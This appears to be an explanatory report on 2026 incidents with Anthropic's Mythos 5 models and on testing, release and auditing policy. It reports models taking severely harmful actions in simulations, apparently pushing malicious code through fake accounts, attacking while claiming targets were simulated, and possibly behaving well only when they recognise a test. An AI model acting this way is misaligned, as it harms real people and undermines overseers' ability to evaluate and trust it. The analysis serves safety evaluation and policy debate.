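Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulation the company later built of the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result shows.

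UK AISI repeated its scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

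A model that recognises a test could distort the results by following the rules because it is being observed, or by breaking them because it treats everyone in the test as simulated. Developers should not use the second possibility to dismiss bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

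Good behaviour is harder to establish through testing. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 runs provide evidence about real use, and they support a rate of at most one in 100. The testers cannot simply discard the 2,700 runs in which the model recognised the test, because it may do so without mentioning it in its output.

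More realistic tests would help, but they are harder to contain. A sealed environment with invented companies is safer than the open internet, but a model can more easily recognise it as a test. Testers could make the sealed copy more convincing, or study records of real use, where monitoring and safeguards stay on. Neither fully replaces a test in real conditions, but the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason not to run such a test with the safeguards off.

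### Guarantee, release or stop

People who want quantitative guarantees before release, including supporters of guaranteed safe AI, think a developer should not release a model unless it can show that the chance of catastrophe is below an agreed limit. Regulators expect this of a nuclear plant, and it seems fair to people who would bear the risk without having chosen it. But nobody can yet calculate such a figure credibly for a general-purpose model. In practice, the requirement would keep the strongest models off the market, which some of its supporters would consider the right result.

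Supporters of gradual release reply that developers learn little about how people will use a model by keeping it in a laboratory. Limited access lets defenders prepare, shows developers which safeguards fail, and brings benefits in the meantime. This argument is persuasive for frequent, repairable errors, such as bad code or false statements about the law, but much weaker for a failure that nobody could undo. It also barely addresses risks before release, although the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Companies often use their newest models internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how they make that decision than about how they decide on public release.

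Others would stop training more capable models. A halt covers the period before release, which no release gate can do, and gives safety research time to catch up. Opponents answer that it would delay useful medicines and software, and that if only the careful companies stop, less careful ones will take the lead. The second objection applies more to a company stopping alone than to an agreement that covers everyone, though such an agreement would need reliable ways to detect cheating. Eight of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared had committed to halting development under some conditions. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace development, but has continued to train models.

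Staged release is defensible when the worst plausible failure is small enough to repair. If the failure could be too large to repair, the developer should have to make the safety argument before a stage begins, even a training or testing stage, and wait if it cannot. Deciding which kind of harm a new model could cause is hard, because the developer has to judge that partly from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

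### Auditors by the end of the year

Outsiders will want to check such a judgement. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House on the first deadlines under an accord they had signed in September. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reports that it sets no penalty for missing the date.

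An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it describes, whether its monitors were switched on, and whether it followed its own policy when it released a model. Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate the others. But an auditor cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has thought to test for, or produce a probability of catastrophe that the science does not yet support. The findings also apply only to the version the auditor examined.

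How well audits work depends largely on the auditor's access and independence. Ziosi and colleagues report that auditors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, while companies worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. In many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotation among auditors on a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. METR's contract with Anthropic addresses some of these problems, since it lets employees share confidential information and runs for an initial eight weeks that can be extended.

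The auditors will also need standards to audit against. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They are therefore due to hire their auditors before the standards are ready, so the first audits may have to measure each company against its own rules.
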